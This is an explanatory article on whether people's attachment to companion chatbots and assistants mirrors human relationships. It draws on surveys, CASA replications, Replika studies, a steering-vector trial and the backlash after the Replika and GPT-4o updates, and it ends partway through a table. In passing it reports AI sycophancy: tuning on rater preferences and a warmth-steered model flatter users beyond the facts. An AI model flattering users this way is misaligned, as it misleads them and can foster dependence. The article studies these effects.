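# Which human social dynamics people reproduce with social AI: attachment, aggression, prejudice and exploitation

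## Social AI and the tests for a human dynamic

Social AI is conversational software that people use for company, support, friendship or romance, whether or not its makers built it for that purpose. Users confide in these systems, flirt with them, insult them and sometimes mourn them, and researchers have wondered since the 1960s how closely this behaviour resembles what people do with one another. If a bond with a chatbot works like a friendship, it should bring both comfort and hurt, but if the resemblance is only superficial, designers and legislators who reason from friendship will make mistakes.

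Social AI comes in three forms. Companion apps, such as Replika and Nomi, sell a relationship with an artificial character. On character platforms, the best known of which is Character.AI, users write characters that other users talk to. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are built for many tasks, and some people also use them for company.

All three run on a language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The operator, or sometimes the user, places instructions ahead of the conversation that describe a persona, such as its name, its manner and perhaps its gender or race. The model writes that character's lines. Before release, developers have raters compare the model's answers, then adjust the model towards the kind the raters chose. This tends to make it warm and obliging, and can lead to sycophancy, meaning agreement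 or flattery beyond what the facts support. Many products also store notes on past chats and give them to the model with each new message, so that the character seems to remember details such as a user's divorce or dog. A company can therefore change a persona for all its users overnight by changing the instructions, the model or the stored notes.

### How many people use it

The broadest recent figure for adults comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey of American internet users by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. Members of the Washington Post's editorial staff helped write the questions. In May 2026, 27% of respondents had used a language model for at least one of seven personal purposes in the past six months. The university's September announcement, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), called these "significant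 emotional or social interactions". That description is generous, because someone who had used a model only to amuse or entertain themselves would count.

The survey's detailed tables (Rainie and Husser, 2026) allow a stricter count. Of the 1,000 people who qualified, 66% had used AI for entertainment, 38% for personal advice, 32% to discuss their feelings, 20% when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. Scaled by the share of internet-using adults who qualified, these figures imply that about 5% of internet-using adults turn to a chatbot when lonely and between 2% and 3% for romance. Those shares are close to the ones in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), a February survey in which 10% of US adults had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*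 (2026) reports that the share for support is twice as high among adults under 30.

Regular social use among adults is harder to measure. Rainie and Husser's figure of 36% daily users covers any use of a chatbot, including for spreadsheets and recipes. In the qualifying group, 24% would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot", which may be a better sign of habit. They make up 6% or 7% of internet-using adults. Another 36% of the group would not miss it at all. Most of these people do not use companion apps. Over six months, 83% of them had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI.

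The best-known figure for teenagers is much higher, and it also relies on a broad definition. It comes from a survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's media, which published the results in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the survey covered 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 and defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", which could include ChatGPT and Claude as well as Replika. *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary by California's school boards association (CSBA), reports that 72% had ever used one, 52% did so at least a few times a month, 21% a few times a week and 13% daily. Yet when Pew Research Center asked American teenagers in autumn 2025 what they had used chatbots for, 16%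 named casual conversation and 12% emotional support or advice. The different questions probably explain most of the gap between 72% and 12%.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who use AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, but only 13% did so at least once a week. The share who had ever done so was 29% among those aged 9 to 12 and 48% among those aged 16 and 17. Of all the children surveyed, 5% said they would take such a problem to a chatbot first, while the great majority chose an adult or a friend.

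### From ELIZA to "computers are social actors"

People behaved socially towards conversational programs long before the programs worked well. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, which searched a user's typed sentence for keywords and rephrased it as a question, as a psychotherapist might, without any model of what the words meant. Weizenbaum later recounted that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, began a conversation with it and soon asked him to leave the room. He took this as a sign that a simple program could cause delusions in ordinary people. The request does not quite show that, because a person may want privacy while typing personal thoughts, as they would when writing a diary, without believing that the program understands them.

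In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford University, tested this kind of anecdote in a programme of experiments. They argued that "computers are social actors" (CASA), meaning that people apply the rules of social life to computers without thinking about it. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports that users in these experiments returned a computer's politeness, held gendered expectations of a computer with gender cues and favoured a computer on their own team. They did so even while denying that a computer warranted such treatment.

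One of the experiments, from 1994, relied on the fact that people assess someone more kindly to their face than when giving their opinion to a third party. Each student took a lesson from a desktop computer, which presented 20 facts about American culture, set a 12-question test, marked eight answers correct and praised its own teaching. Ten students then rated the session on that same computer, and ten on an identical one in another room. The experimenters had removed nearly every human touch, so the computer had no voice or face and referred to itself as "this computer", never as "I". Students who used the same computer for the rating gave it an average score of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who used the other one. The gap was about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for psychology but also very uncertain with only ten people in each group.

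Nobody repeated the experiment directly for almost thirty years. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) then followed the original scripts with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands and found nothing like the original result. Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. In 1994, students' answers had also varied less on the teaching machine, which Nass and colleagues interpreted as a sign of white lies, but the replication did not find this difference either. Its sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

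Heyselaar's explanation is that the effect fades as a technology loses its novelty, and a computer that behaved socially at all was still novel in the early 1990s. Heyselaar also raises the possibility that the participants were polite in both rooms because people now assume that computers share data. Both groups scored about the same as the polite group of 1994, which would fit that explanation, though averages from two countries three decades apart make a poor comparison. Age may matter too. The preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect while older adults do, particularly those aged 43 to 51. Heyselaar's participants were 23 on average, so the null result may have as much to do with their age as with the desktop.

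Other replications had similar but less stark results. The open-science network FORRT keeps a register of replications, which lists one attempt to replicate *Are People Polite to Computers?*. That attempt used robots, in 2020, and failed. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated a 2019 study of chatbots that write in an informal, personal style. The style still made users feel more strongly that someone was present, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original study.

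These results refute the claim that everyone responds socially to every computer. They are much weaker evidence about how people respond to a chatbot that uses the word "I", has a name and brings up last week's conversation. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the effect should still hold for language models, because they are new and give richer social cues than desktop computers did. If the effect depends on novelty, though, it should fade as people get used to language models.

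### Why people do it

Three competing explanations could each account for the behavior of Weizenbaum's secretary. An experimenter can distinguish between them by keeping every word on the screen the same and changing only what the user knows about the other party.

On the first account, social responses to machines are automatic. Reeves and Nass held that human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially, so people react socially to a social cue before they reflect on it. Heyselaar quotes them as saying that "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic". If so, adding social cues should change users' responses a lot, telling them that they are talking to a program should change little, and sceptics and engineers should respond much as everyone else does. The original account also predicts that experience makes no difference, and the replication undermined that prediction.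 A later version holds that people have learned separate habits for dealing with media and apply those, so their responses could change with practice and become less like their responses to humans.

The second explanation is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. On this view, users believe, at least partly, that the machine has a mind. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) describes two motives for anthropomorphism: a need for company, which grows when other people are absent, and a need to understand and control one's surroundings, since an unpredictable object is easier to deal with if it seems to have intentions. If this explanation is right, a convincing reminder that nobody is there should weaken the response, and lonely users should respond more strongly. Some users do hold such beliefs, as 36% of the qualifying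 group in the Elon survey agreed that AI cares about their well-being. Common Sense Media found that 45% of young AI users who at least sometimes feel lonely had discussed their feelings with AI, against 31% of the rest. This is weak support, because a lonely child has more reason to talk to anything, whether or not they believe it has a mind.

Alternatively, the user may be knowingly playing. People cry at films without believing the deaths are real, and talking with a persona can be like taking part in a story. A player can say at any moment that the character is a program. If users are playing, they should also go further than they would with a person, in tenderness or in cruelty, because no one is there to be hurt, and they should stop behaving that way when the game ends. In the Elon group, 17% had used AI to roleplay scenarios, and 45% called it just a tool, like a search engine or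 a calculator.

Asking users does not settle which explanation is right. One respondent to the Imagining the Digital Future Center wrote that AI does not care about its users but is good at making them feel that it does. That answer rules out belief as the explanation, but not the other two. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. When the options included "just a tool", 17% of the group said AI had become somewhat like a friend or confidante, but 31% said yes when asked elsewhere in the same questionnaire whether they considered AI a friend.

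### Same triggers, same pattern, same consequences

People's behaviour is better evidence, and three tests show how closely it matches how they treat one another. The first is whether the cues that trigger a behaviour between people also trigger it with social AI. The politeness experiment tested this, using as its cue being asked for an opinion by the party under assessment.

The second test concerns the pattern and size of the behaviour. It needs a human comparison, a condition in the same study in which participants deal with a person or believe they do. Nass and colleagues' conditions were two computers and a paper questionnaire, so even a perfect replication could show only that students are polite to a machine, not that they are as polite to it as they are to a teacher. Studies that include people tend to find differences. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites 2025 work by Lazebnik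 and colleagues in which people were polite to AI, but their politeness declined over the course of a conversation, and did so faster than between humans.

The third test is whether the behaviour has the same consequences, for the user and for other people. These include carry-over, a change in how someone treats people that results from how they treat an AI system or are treated by it. This evidence is the hardest to get because it takes weeks of follow-up, whereas a test of triggers can take an afternoon. The explanations also differ most in practice on this test, since an automatic habit might well carry over to people, while play should mostly stay within the interaction with the AI.

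A behaviour can pass the first test and fail the third, as in this invented case. Nadia tells a companion app's persona that she has failed her nursing exam. The persona replies that it once failed an exam too, and hid the letter from its parents. Touched, Nadia tells it something she has never told anyone. She is responding to an ordinary human cue. Self-disclosure, which means telling another person something personal, invites more of the same when the other person returns it.

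If a classmate had told Nadia the same story, the classmate would have taken a risk, and each would now know something the other wanted kept quiet. In the spring, the classmate might panic the night before resitting the exam and ring Nadia, who would go round. The letter and parents in the persona's story never existed, and the persona will have no exam to resit. Nadia may sleep better after either conversation, but only the one with the classmate gives her somebody to ring, or somebody who might ring her.

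## Replika: how users become attached

Much of the research on bonds with social AI concerns users of Replika, a companion app that the San Francisco company Luka released in November 2017. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, traces it to a chatbot she built from the text messages of a friend who had died. In the free version the persona is a friend, and subscribers can make it a partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. The company claims more than 42 million users, according to Singapore Management University, though that total may include many people who tried the app once and left.

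*I created an AI boyfriend. He was charming — and deeply troubling* (Marigold and Logel, 2026) describes how Denise Marigold, a relationship researcher with a husband of 20 years, started using Replika. She paid for the Pro version, made her persona look like a handsome middle-aged man, named it Nate and chatted with it for a few weeks.

### From small talk to exclusivity

Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues (2022), in *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships*, interviewed 25 people over 12 weeks as their relationships with Replika formed. The relationships grew gradually, mostly as social penetration theory predicts. The psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out this theory in 1973. It holds that two people become close by telling each other increasingly personal things, and that they go further only while the benefits seem to outweigh the drawbacks. The relationships varied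 a lot, so the course described here is common, but some users will skip parts of it or stop early.

Attachment starts with low-risk disclosures, such as a complaint about work. *My Chatbot Companion* (Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues, 2021), an earlier interview study of 18 established users, found that self-disclosure depended on trust, which had both a practical and an emotional basis. Friends also disclose more as trust grows, but they start small because a listener might laugh or tell somebody else. Replika users often felt safer disclosing personal information to the chatbot, according to PsyPost's *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children*. They were right in one respect, since the chatbot has no contact with their acquaintances, but the company receives everything they type. Without the risk of gossip, though, users learn less about the listener, because between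 people a kept secret is evidence that the listener can be trusted with another.

The persona's reply matters as much as the user's confession. Replika praises its users and tends to turn the conversation towards feelings, and companion chatbots generally mirror a user's emotions turn by turn. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) applied fifty years of research on close relationships to such exchanges and concluded that people can experience a chatbot's responses as supportive and feel connected as a result. A friend's sympathy has the same effect, but people also learn something from it that they can't learn from a persona that sympathises with everyone, because the friend could have been bored or thought they were in the wrong.

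After some weeks, the persona may bring up a sister's illness or a job interview that the user mentioned earlier. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who wrote of a companion, "She knows so much about me, and we are so much alike." When a friend remembers a detail like this, people take it as a sign that the friend has thought about them since they last met. The persona retrieves the detail from stored notes, and nobody was thinking about the user between conversations.

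By this stage, users may talk to Replika at regular times of day. A study of 14 Replika users found people chatting before bed or during lunch, possibly for hours. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) surveyed 204 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30. These users liked the chatbots' humanlike warmth, but also that the bots were always available and endlessly tolerant, as no friend is. Habit holds human friendships together too, but friends have to fit around each other's work, sleep and moods. A Replika user has to fit around little except technical faults, which Skjuve and colleagues found could set a relationship back.

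A few users go on to promise exclusivity. In a study described by PsyPost, a 66-year-old man told researchers, "She is my wife and I love her so much!", and a 36-year-old woman said that she was pregnant in her current role play. Their commitment resembles a marriage in its language, milestones and sometimes intensity, but the persona has no one else to give up and cannot decline. The woman's phrase "role play" suggests that users can feel strongly while knowing that they are playing. Users in *She's Like a Person but Better* likewise formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities.

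### The same answers under true and false labels

Interviews with devoted users cannot show how much of their closeness to the chatbot comes from its words and how much from their beliefs about it. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) separated the two by keeping the words the same and changing who participants believed had written them.

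The 492 participants were students in Germany, aged 18 to 35. They completed a text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering questions designed to bring them closer quickly. Each participant answered eight questions and read the partner's answer to each. Some participants made small talk, while others discussed deeper subjects, such as their most treasured memory.

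Six students in a laboratory wrote half of the partner's answers in advance. Google's PaLM 2, a model now long out of date, generated the other half, also in advance, from a one-sentence instruction to invent six students and answer as them. A fake waiting room and random delays made the exchange seem live. Afterwards, participants rated how close they felt to their partner by picking one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles, with more overlap giving a higher score.

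Among the 322 participants who believed their partner was human, average closeness after deep talk was 4.48 with an invented student and 3.85 with a real one. After small talk, closeness was higher with real students (4.33 against 3.82), but that difference could be due to chance. The model's deep-talk answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, which was the study's measure of self-disclosure. Participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more, but the correlation was only 0.24 and was based on just 12 sets of answers, so something else about the invented students may explain the greater closeness after deep talk.

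The team told another 170 participants that their partner was an AI, which was true for about half of them. For deep talk, closeness averaged 3.72 among participants told their partner was an AI and 4.17 among those told it was a human, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants who expected an AI also wrote answers that were about 8% shorter. Even so, their closeness rose by 1.0 points over the conversation, compared with 1.2 points among those who expected a person.

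The paper's full title adds that AI did better "only when labelled as human", but its statistics don't fully support that claim. Under the AI label, both sets of answers averaged about 3.7, so the AI's advantage disappeared. But the difference in the AI's advantage between the two labels was not statistically significant.

Most of the closeness did not depend on believing that the partner was human. This fits both the view that social responses are automatic and the view that users are knowingly playing, though a fully automatic response should not have weakened when the partner was labelled an AI. The experiment also includes a human comparison, which most research on social AI lacks, and the results were similar in size for both kinds of partner. But it covers only the first 15 minutes, and every answer was written in advance, so the students felt closer to partners who did not respond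 to anything they said.

### A month with warmer and colder models

RC Trust's *Only time will tell* describes Pi and Hunter's review of 17 longitudinal studies of AI companionship. They found that most of the studies compared users only before and after, and few tracked how users changed in between.

In a trial by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, researchers tracked users from week to week. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report the trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how strongly a model acted as if it sought a relationship with its user, by joking, expressing emotions, claiming experiences of its own, disclosing more over time and showing an interest in the user.

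They controlled this with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a further list, v, on thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and the other reserved. They then added a multiple of v to the activations at one layer of the model, so that

a becomes a + λv,

where a stands for the original activations and λ for the dose. A positive λ makes warm replies more likely and a negative λ makes them less likely. The trial used five doses from −1, which produced a cold and formal model, to +1, the warmest. At 0 the model was ordinary Llama 3.1, which Meta had released for anyone to use. Unlike a written instruction, the vector kept working when a user asked the model to change its manner.

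In spring 2025, 1,996 British adults began four weeks of conversations with one of these versions, for five to ten minutes each weekday. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters or debate government policy, and to use a model that either remembered earlier conversations or didn't. Another 1,506 people had a single session. Kirk and colleagues compared the warm versions with the cold ones, mostly on scales from 0 to 100.

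| Measure in the trial by Kirk and colleagues | Warm versions minus cold, in points |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations had ended | 6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Relying on the AI for advice and problems | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |

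Attachment and enjoyment peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1. The researchers compare this drop to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human.

In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because they had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Over the same four weeks, sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with warm ones. The feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week. Novelty wears off in human friendships too, but people normally come to feel more understood.

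Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern known from research on addiction. They classify 23% of participants as showing it. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show the pattern, or one more for every 11 if the conversations were also personal. Their term for this group, "dependency", is too strong, because anyone whose sadness rose at all while their enjoyment fell at all could count, and most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when everybody was about to lose access. Some may also have been sorry to see a paid and pleasant study end, though that cannot explain the gap between warm and cold versions, because participants were assigned to them at random.

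The researchers also tested whether participants would choose to say goodbye to the AI. At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and could either leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye. Of those who had chatted for a month, 44% stayed, twice the odds for people who had had one session. Politeness may explain part of this difference, since people may feel more obliged to say goodbye after a month of daily conversation than after a single meeting. Overall, participants were about as likely to say goodbye to cold versions as to warm ones. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 4% for the other versions.

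Giving the model a memory had no significant effect on most outcomes, and only a small one on whether participants saw the AI as a friend. Participants did notice the difference, rating their model's memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it did not. They also rated warm models without memory 13 points more personalised than cold ones. Remembered details may therefore contribute less to a bond than users' accounts suggest, although a month of short conversations gives a model less to remember than years with Replika.

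### Measuring attachment, and who forms it

In psychology, attachment style is a person's usual way of behaving in close relationships. Anxious people fear rejection and want reassurance, while avoidant people dislike depending on others. Cosmos' *Is your chatbot your friend?* reports that Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio of Waseda University in Japan applied this idea to chatbots and built a scale with the same two dimensions. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* describes anxiety towards AI as a need for emotional reassurance and a fear of inadequate responses, and avoidance as discomfort with closeness to AI and a preference for emotional distance.

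Such a scale measures how someone relates to AI but doesn't show whether they have a bond with it. Someone with a calm, trusting attachment to a Replika persona should score low on anxiety, as should someone who uses ChatGPT only to convert recipes.

In *Attachment to Artificial Intelligence*, Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2026) developed a scale to measure how strongly people are attached to AI, using five studies with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, lists the scale's three parts: emotional closeness, using AI in place of human contact, and treating AI with respect or moral consideration. A high score can therefore reflect respectful treatment of AI as well as affection for it.

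People who are lonely, socially anxious or anxiously attached to other people tend to score higher on this scale, as do people with greater positive well-being. *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* (Ciriello, Gal and Turel, 2026), which surveyed 277 active companion users, treats loneliness as only part of the explanation for attachment, since people's use of intimacy to cope with loneliness varies with attachment style and age. In a survey before the British trial, a third of participants had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Younger people were more likely to have done so, and heavy users of AI were far more likely.

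People with anxious attachment also tend to have more trouble controlling their chatbot use, according to PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*. These links come from questionnaires, which cannot show cause and effect. Anxious people may seek out chatbots, or a chatbot that is always available may prolong their anxiety by making it easier to put off dealing with people.

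### Companion roles and signs of addiction

The role a companion plays may matter too. For *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal and colleagues collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities, more than half from the one about Replika. They used a language model to find 8,207 exchanges with companions, assign a role to the companion in each and look for signs of addiction. The companion was a friend in 36% of the exchanges, a romantic partner in 31% and a coach in 13%. In the rest, it was a guardian, therapist, artist, twin, soulmate, philosopher or caretaker.

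The signs come from the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six-part model of behavioural addiction, in which an activity dominates a person's thoughts, changes their mood, takes up more and more time, causes distress when it stops, conflicts with the rest of life, and draws them back after attempts to quit. With romantic partners, 38% of exchanges were classified as showing mood change and 15% as showing "attachment". Disruption of daily life was most common with coaches, at 25%, followed by guardians at 19% and friends at 17%.

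Agarwal and colleagues use "attachment" to mean escalating use, one of Griffiths' components of addiction, which psychologists call tolerance. Someone can spend more and more time on a fruit machine without turning to it for comfort or feeling safer because it exists, so the 15% is weak evidence about attachment in the strict sense. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review of research on problematic AI use, found that five of eight studies of emotional dependence on AI also used addiction measures for questions about attachment.

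The signs of addiction are also easy to trigger. One user sent an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and was left blushing and distracted at work, which the researchers count as two signs. Someone with a new crush on a person would show the same signs just as easily. The paper links soulmates to especially strong attachment, but they account for fewer than 150 exchanges. The result for coaches rests on about 1,100 exchanges and is more interesting because it suggests that romantic roles are not the only ones to worry about. But people often look for a coach when their lives are already in disorder, and a Reddit post rarely makes clear whether the disorder or the AI coach came first.

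### Whether it is attachment

Attachment in the strict sense is a bond in which a person seeks closeness to a figure, turns to it in distress, draws security from it and suffers when separated from it. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues in a May 2026 working paper, summarised in HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, that users of AI companions meet all four criteria. He calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they offer instant access and steady affirmation with little risk of rejection, and arguably surpass human partners in these respects. In a 2026 review of 12 studies in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Impram, Szabo and colleagues conclude instead that the evidence does not yet show attachment. Whether these bonds count as attachment depends largely on how strictly one applies each criterion.

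As evidence that users seek closeness to Replika, De Freitas cites the 14 users who chatted with it at lunch and before bed. They plainly sought contact, but attachment theory predicts more specifically that people will seek the figure more when they are frightened, ill or tired. A daily routine is poor evidence of that, since people also open a game or a newspaper at fixed times. De Freitas also cites a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. This shows how much some people value the app, but not when they seek contact with it.

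The evidence that people turn to AI when distressed is stronger. Some adults in the Elon University survey turned to a chatbot when lonely, though very few of the children surveyed by Common Sense Media would take a personal problem to one first. *Human-AI attachment*, a 2026 review, describes a strict standard for attachment that also requires a person to consistently find safety or comfort in the AI. In the British trial, warm versions of the AI improved people's mood slightly more than cold ones, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month. Some Replika users probably meet the strict standard, while most people who occasionally confide in ChatGPT do not.

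Distress at separation is the only sign of attachment with evidence from a randomised trial. Participants were sadder to finish a week with a warm model, although average sadness across the trial was below the midpoint of the scale. The question asked about the end of "my conversations with the AI", which people could be sad about without being attached, as they can be when a television series ends. Attachment is to a particular figure, so the decisive test is whether an equally capable replacement would console the user. The trial did not offer a replacement, but some users have grieved when a company altered their companion and left them with a working chatbot, which is closer to what attachment theory requires.

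The evidence is weakest on whether users draw security from the bond, which distinguishes attachment from need. Developmental psychologists test for this by watching whether a toddler explores a strange room more freely when a parent is there. An adult equivalent would be applying for a harder job, or going to a party alone, because the companion is there to come back to. The British trial did not measure anything like this, and its warm models had no detectable benefit for users' emotional or social health. Reddit users credit AI coaches with personal growth, but their posts cannot establish whether the growth came from feeling secure or just from good advice.

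De Freitas is therefore right that something resembling three of the marks appears in some users, but the critics have a stronger case about whether to call it attachment. The four marks describe a single bond, and these studies find them in different people using different measures. A user who misses the app at bedtime may not turn to it after a bereavement. To test for attachment, researchers would have to follow the same users through ordinary days, bad days and a separation from the app, and ask them the same questions about their closest friend for comparison.

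### What strengthens or loosens the bond

Designers can influence the bond, whatever it is called. The clearest evidence is for warmth, which had the most effect at a moderate dose. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 already scored 0.28 on their scale, and that models had been getting warmer since 2023. Warmth also made the steered model more sycophantic in tests, with sycophantic behaviour rising from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. Developers who choose between models by asking people to rate single conversations will tend to select too much warmth, because its appeal is greatest at the start and then fades.

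A persona that confides in its user probably strengthens the bond too, if the explanation of Kleinert and colleagues is right. Such confidences can also make the persona seem to need care, and De Freitas points out that users feel responsible for companions because they appear to need care as well as give it. This departs from the strict model of attachment, in which support goes one way, as from parent to infant. Laestadius (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, analysed users' reports about Replika and found harms like those of dysfunctional human relationships, arising from the same features that brought benefits. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) adds that relationships with a companion have no natural endpoint. Human friendships can fade without anyone deciding to end them, for example when a friend moves away or marries.

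Telling people that their partner is an AI weakens attachment modestly, and switching off its memory seems to do little. Making the AI more reserved has a larger effect, and although this makes it less appealing, the difference may shrink with time. Participants in the British trial grew to like the cold versions more over four weeks, though they still found the warm ones slightly more engaging at the end. Keeping to practical subjects also weakens attachment. By the end of the month, reliance on the AI was 10 points higher among those who discussed personal matters than among those who debated policy.

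A companion could also encourage its user to spend time with other people, but the timing matters. One Reddit user had been exchanging hugs and goodnight kisses with a persona called Riku. When the user shared some good news, Riku replied that they should also meet people and tell them their story. The advice was sensible, but Riku had never talked that way before, and the user described being in shock.

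## Grief after updates to Replika and ChatGPT

In February 2023, Luka removed erotic roleplay from Replika worldwide without telling users beforehand. The feature had let subscribers flirt and have sexual conversations with their personas, and Luka removed it after Italy's data protection authority objected that children might see such material. For the seven weeks the change lasted, personas that had welcomed a user's advances replied "let's change the subject".

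De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that, after the update, users did not know why their personas had changed or whether the change was permanent. Many wrote about rejection and heartbreak on Reddit, where moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let anyone who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version. Kuyda said the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

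OpenAI set off a similar reaction with a general-purpose assistant. On 7 August 2025 it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI gave users no transition period (Willison, 2025), and conversations begun with GPT-4o reopened in GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

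Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, he also called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people "depended on in their workflows". The protest continued, and Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, links part of it to a change OpenAI confirmed in September that let ChatGPT move emotional conversations to a model other than the one the user had picked.

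On 29 January 2026 OpenAI, which had promised "plenty of notice", announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that some users had preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth". It said that newer models offered more of both, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That share probably understates the demand, because the company seems to have counted all its users, including those on free accounts who could not choose the model. Developers could still use GPT-4o, but only in an older version than the one that had been in ChatGPT.

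### Reddit before and after

De Freitas and his colleagues studied both events for *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), they analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit communities about Replika and ChatGPT, from the 30 days before and after each update. They classified each post as positive, neutral or negative, identified its main emotion, and noted whether it explicitly expressed loss or mentioned mental health.

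Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% of posts about Replika and from 20% to 33% of posts about ChatGPT. Users also expressed sadness and anger about a loss more often, writing that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the posts expressing this kind of loss in the Replika communities, and 15% in the ChatGPT communities, also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope".

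An update works as a natural experiment, an event outside the participants' control that changes their situation much as an experimenter would. Unlike a questionnaire, it can help researchers separate cause from effect. The company chose the date, not the users, and their mood can't have caused the update. If a community's mood changes suddenly on that date, the update is probably the cause.

Such an event leaves no unaffected group of users for comparison. In the 2024 paper, which covered only Replika, De Freitas and colleagues partly made up for this by looking at the same weeks of 2022 and at a later Replika update that added a feature. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the removal of erotic roleplay but fell slightly in both comparisons, so the season or a general dislike of updates is unlikely to explain the rise.

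The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the 2024 paper, a program trained on tweets classified Replika posts from nearly the same weeks. On average, it rated about 25% of each day's posts as negative before the update and 38% after, an increase about half as large as in the later study. The number of posts per day quadrupled, from 93 to 374. Some of the added negativity may have come from unhappy people who had not been posting before, which would raise the average without anyone's mood having changed.

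ChatGPT's case is harder to interpret because OpenAI withdrew several models at once. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that developers complained of worse performance while other users mourned friends and romantic partners. A 13-point rise in negative posts could therefore include many complaints about performance alone.

De Freitas told Boles that the mental health figures come from the language in posts, not from clinical assessments, and that people who post on Reddit are probably heavier users than average. The 20% and 15% are also shares of only the posts about loss, which are a minority. When the team searched all the Replika posts of early 2023 for phrases such as "I want to die" and "I feel alone", they found them in 4 posts before the update and 63 after. The proportion rose fivefold, but to fewer than one post in 150. The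 study can't show whether losing a Replika partner hurts as much as losing a human one, because it didn't collect posts from people whose human partners had just left them.

### Compared with a pet, a car and a favourite app

The same group had earlier asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things they were fond of no longer existed. On a scale from 0 to 100, their expected mourning averaged 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. But their expected disappointment did not differ reliably between Replika and a favourite app or car. These users seem to distinguish between missing a useful product and mourning a companion, and they put Replika closer to the pet.

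However, the list left out the most interesting comparison, a human being. The researchers also recruited participants through Replika's official forums with help from its chief executive. In addition, people tend to overestimate how badly a future loss will affect them.

Two further experiments, with 320 and 302 users of companion apps, tested which kinds of change people would mourn. Each participant read about one imaginary update to their own companion.

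| Imagined update | Average mourning, out of 100 |
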